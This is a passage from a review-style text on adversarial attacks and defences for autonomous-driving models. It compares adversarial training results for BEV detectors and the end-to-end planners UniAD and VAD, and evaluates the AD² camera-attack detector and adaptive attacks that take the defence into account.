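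*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports an almost complete recovery in detection scores after training on camouflaged vehicles. Camouflage lowered BEVFormer's score from 0.618 to 0.191, and further training raised the score under attack to 0.615. For CVT, another transformer that builds a BEV representation, the corresponding scores were 0.609, 0.307 and 0.567. The training images used different camera set-ups from the test images, so the detectors hadn't just memorized the views. But a detector retrained on one camouflage method could still fail on a pattern optimized against the retrained version.

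Such protection can be narrow. *SABER* (2025) reports training BEVDet for two more epochs on data that included 10% PGD images. An adversarial 3D object placed in the scene still substantially reduced the detector's mAP and NDS, even though it had been optimized on the original BEVDet rather than the retrained one. Training on faint noise evidently didn't teach the detector to ignore a conspicuous object, though longer training might have helped more.

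Only BEVFormer was trained on the kind of attack later used to test it, so its recovery and BEVDet's failure are not evidence that adversarial training suits transformers better than CNNs. A fair comparison would train both models on the same attacks and then optimize new attacks against each model.

### Training UniAD and VAD

End-to-end models are harder to defend because they perform several tasks at once. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added adversarial noise to the images and to the features passed between parts of the network. In UniAD, they added noise at five places, covering tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction and planning. They designed all the noise to raise the model's total loss, and they adjusted the weight of each task during training.

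The table shows the average error of the planned path, in metres, on recorded nuScenes scenes:

| Model | Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | Standard PGD training | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| UniAD | Module-wise | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD | Standard PGD training | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
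| VAD | Module-wise | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

The defence clearly helped UniAD, reducing its error under PGD by 29% while raising its error without an attack by 19%. It helped VAD little under attack and raised its error without an attack by 48%, to 1.08 metres, which is higher than the original VAD's error under PGD. The text of the paper gives an improvement of 0.58 metres for VAD, but the table shows at most 0.11 metres compared with ordinary training.

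After module-wise training, VAD's error was lower under PGD than without an attack, although an attack should raise it. Either the attack failed or the two figures come from different test conditions. The UniAD results don't have this problem.

Both models are transformers, so the large difference between them must have another cause. The study did not test a convolutional driving model. In UniAD, adding noise was most useful at the link from tracking to motion prediction, which carries the network's information about each road user. Training took three passes through the data, each lasting about a day on eight large graphics processors.

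### Recognizing manipulated camera images

An attack detector leaves the driving model unchanged and warns when the model's input looks manipulated. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents one for three attacks on cameras: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the image stabilizer, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that add ghost objects.

They first measured how these attacks affected two driving models, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Constant blur lowered TransFuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5. The other results were erratic, and InterFuser's score rose to 100 under some kinds of interference. With a single route, one collision or running one red light can change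 the score a great deal.

AD² takes images from three cameras at two successive moments. A small CNN turns each image into 64 numbers. One transformer block then checks whether the overlapping camera views agree, and another checks whether the scene has changed too abruptly. The final layer labels the images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

AD², an attention-based detector, labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector based on a ResNet, reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters. The two detectors differ in their whole design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attention.

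The perfect score also comes from an easy test, because AD² was trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator, though on a different route. Methods trained only on normal images detected the blur but couldn't reliably tell the other two attacks from normal images, which suggests that unfamiliar attacks would be harder to catch. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second.

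### Attackers who know about the defence

Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about AD². An attacker who does can try to mislead the driving model and the detector together:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta) - c \, D(x + \delta)$$

where $D$ is the detector's score for a manipulated image and $c$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding an alarm. Carlini and Wagner used attacks adapted in this way to bypass ten published detectors in 2017, and many defences for citation graphs failed for the same reason. Sahu and colleagues reply that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce on a road. That is plausible for blur and stripes, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which their attacker adds digitally.

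Defences can also look strong because they hide the gradient. If a predictor rounds every position to the nearest 10 centimetres, a tiny change to the track usually has no effect on the forecast, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. An attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, or who searches by querying the predictor, may find that the weakness is still there. AgentFormer's random vector caused a milder version of this problem until Cao and colleagues replaced it with its average. Against randomized smoothing, an attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies.

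Some of the driving studies tested attackers who knew about the defence. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues calculated gradients through their track smoothing, so the 26% reduction already allows for such an attacker. The study of UniAD and VAD included three attacks that added noise between the parts of the network, as its module-wise training does. This training helped against all three, but least when each part's noise targeted that part's own task. These attacks require access to the car's internal computations, so they are a demanding test but unlikely on the road.

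Even if a detector withstands informed attackers, designers must still decide what the car should do after an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but they leave this to future work. If the backup controller relies on the same cameras, it will receive the same manipulated images. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could also trigger the alarm.
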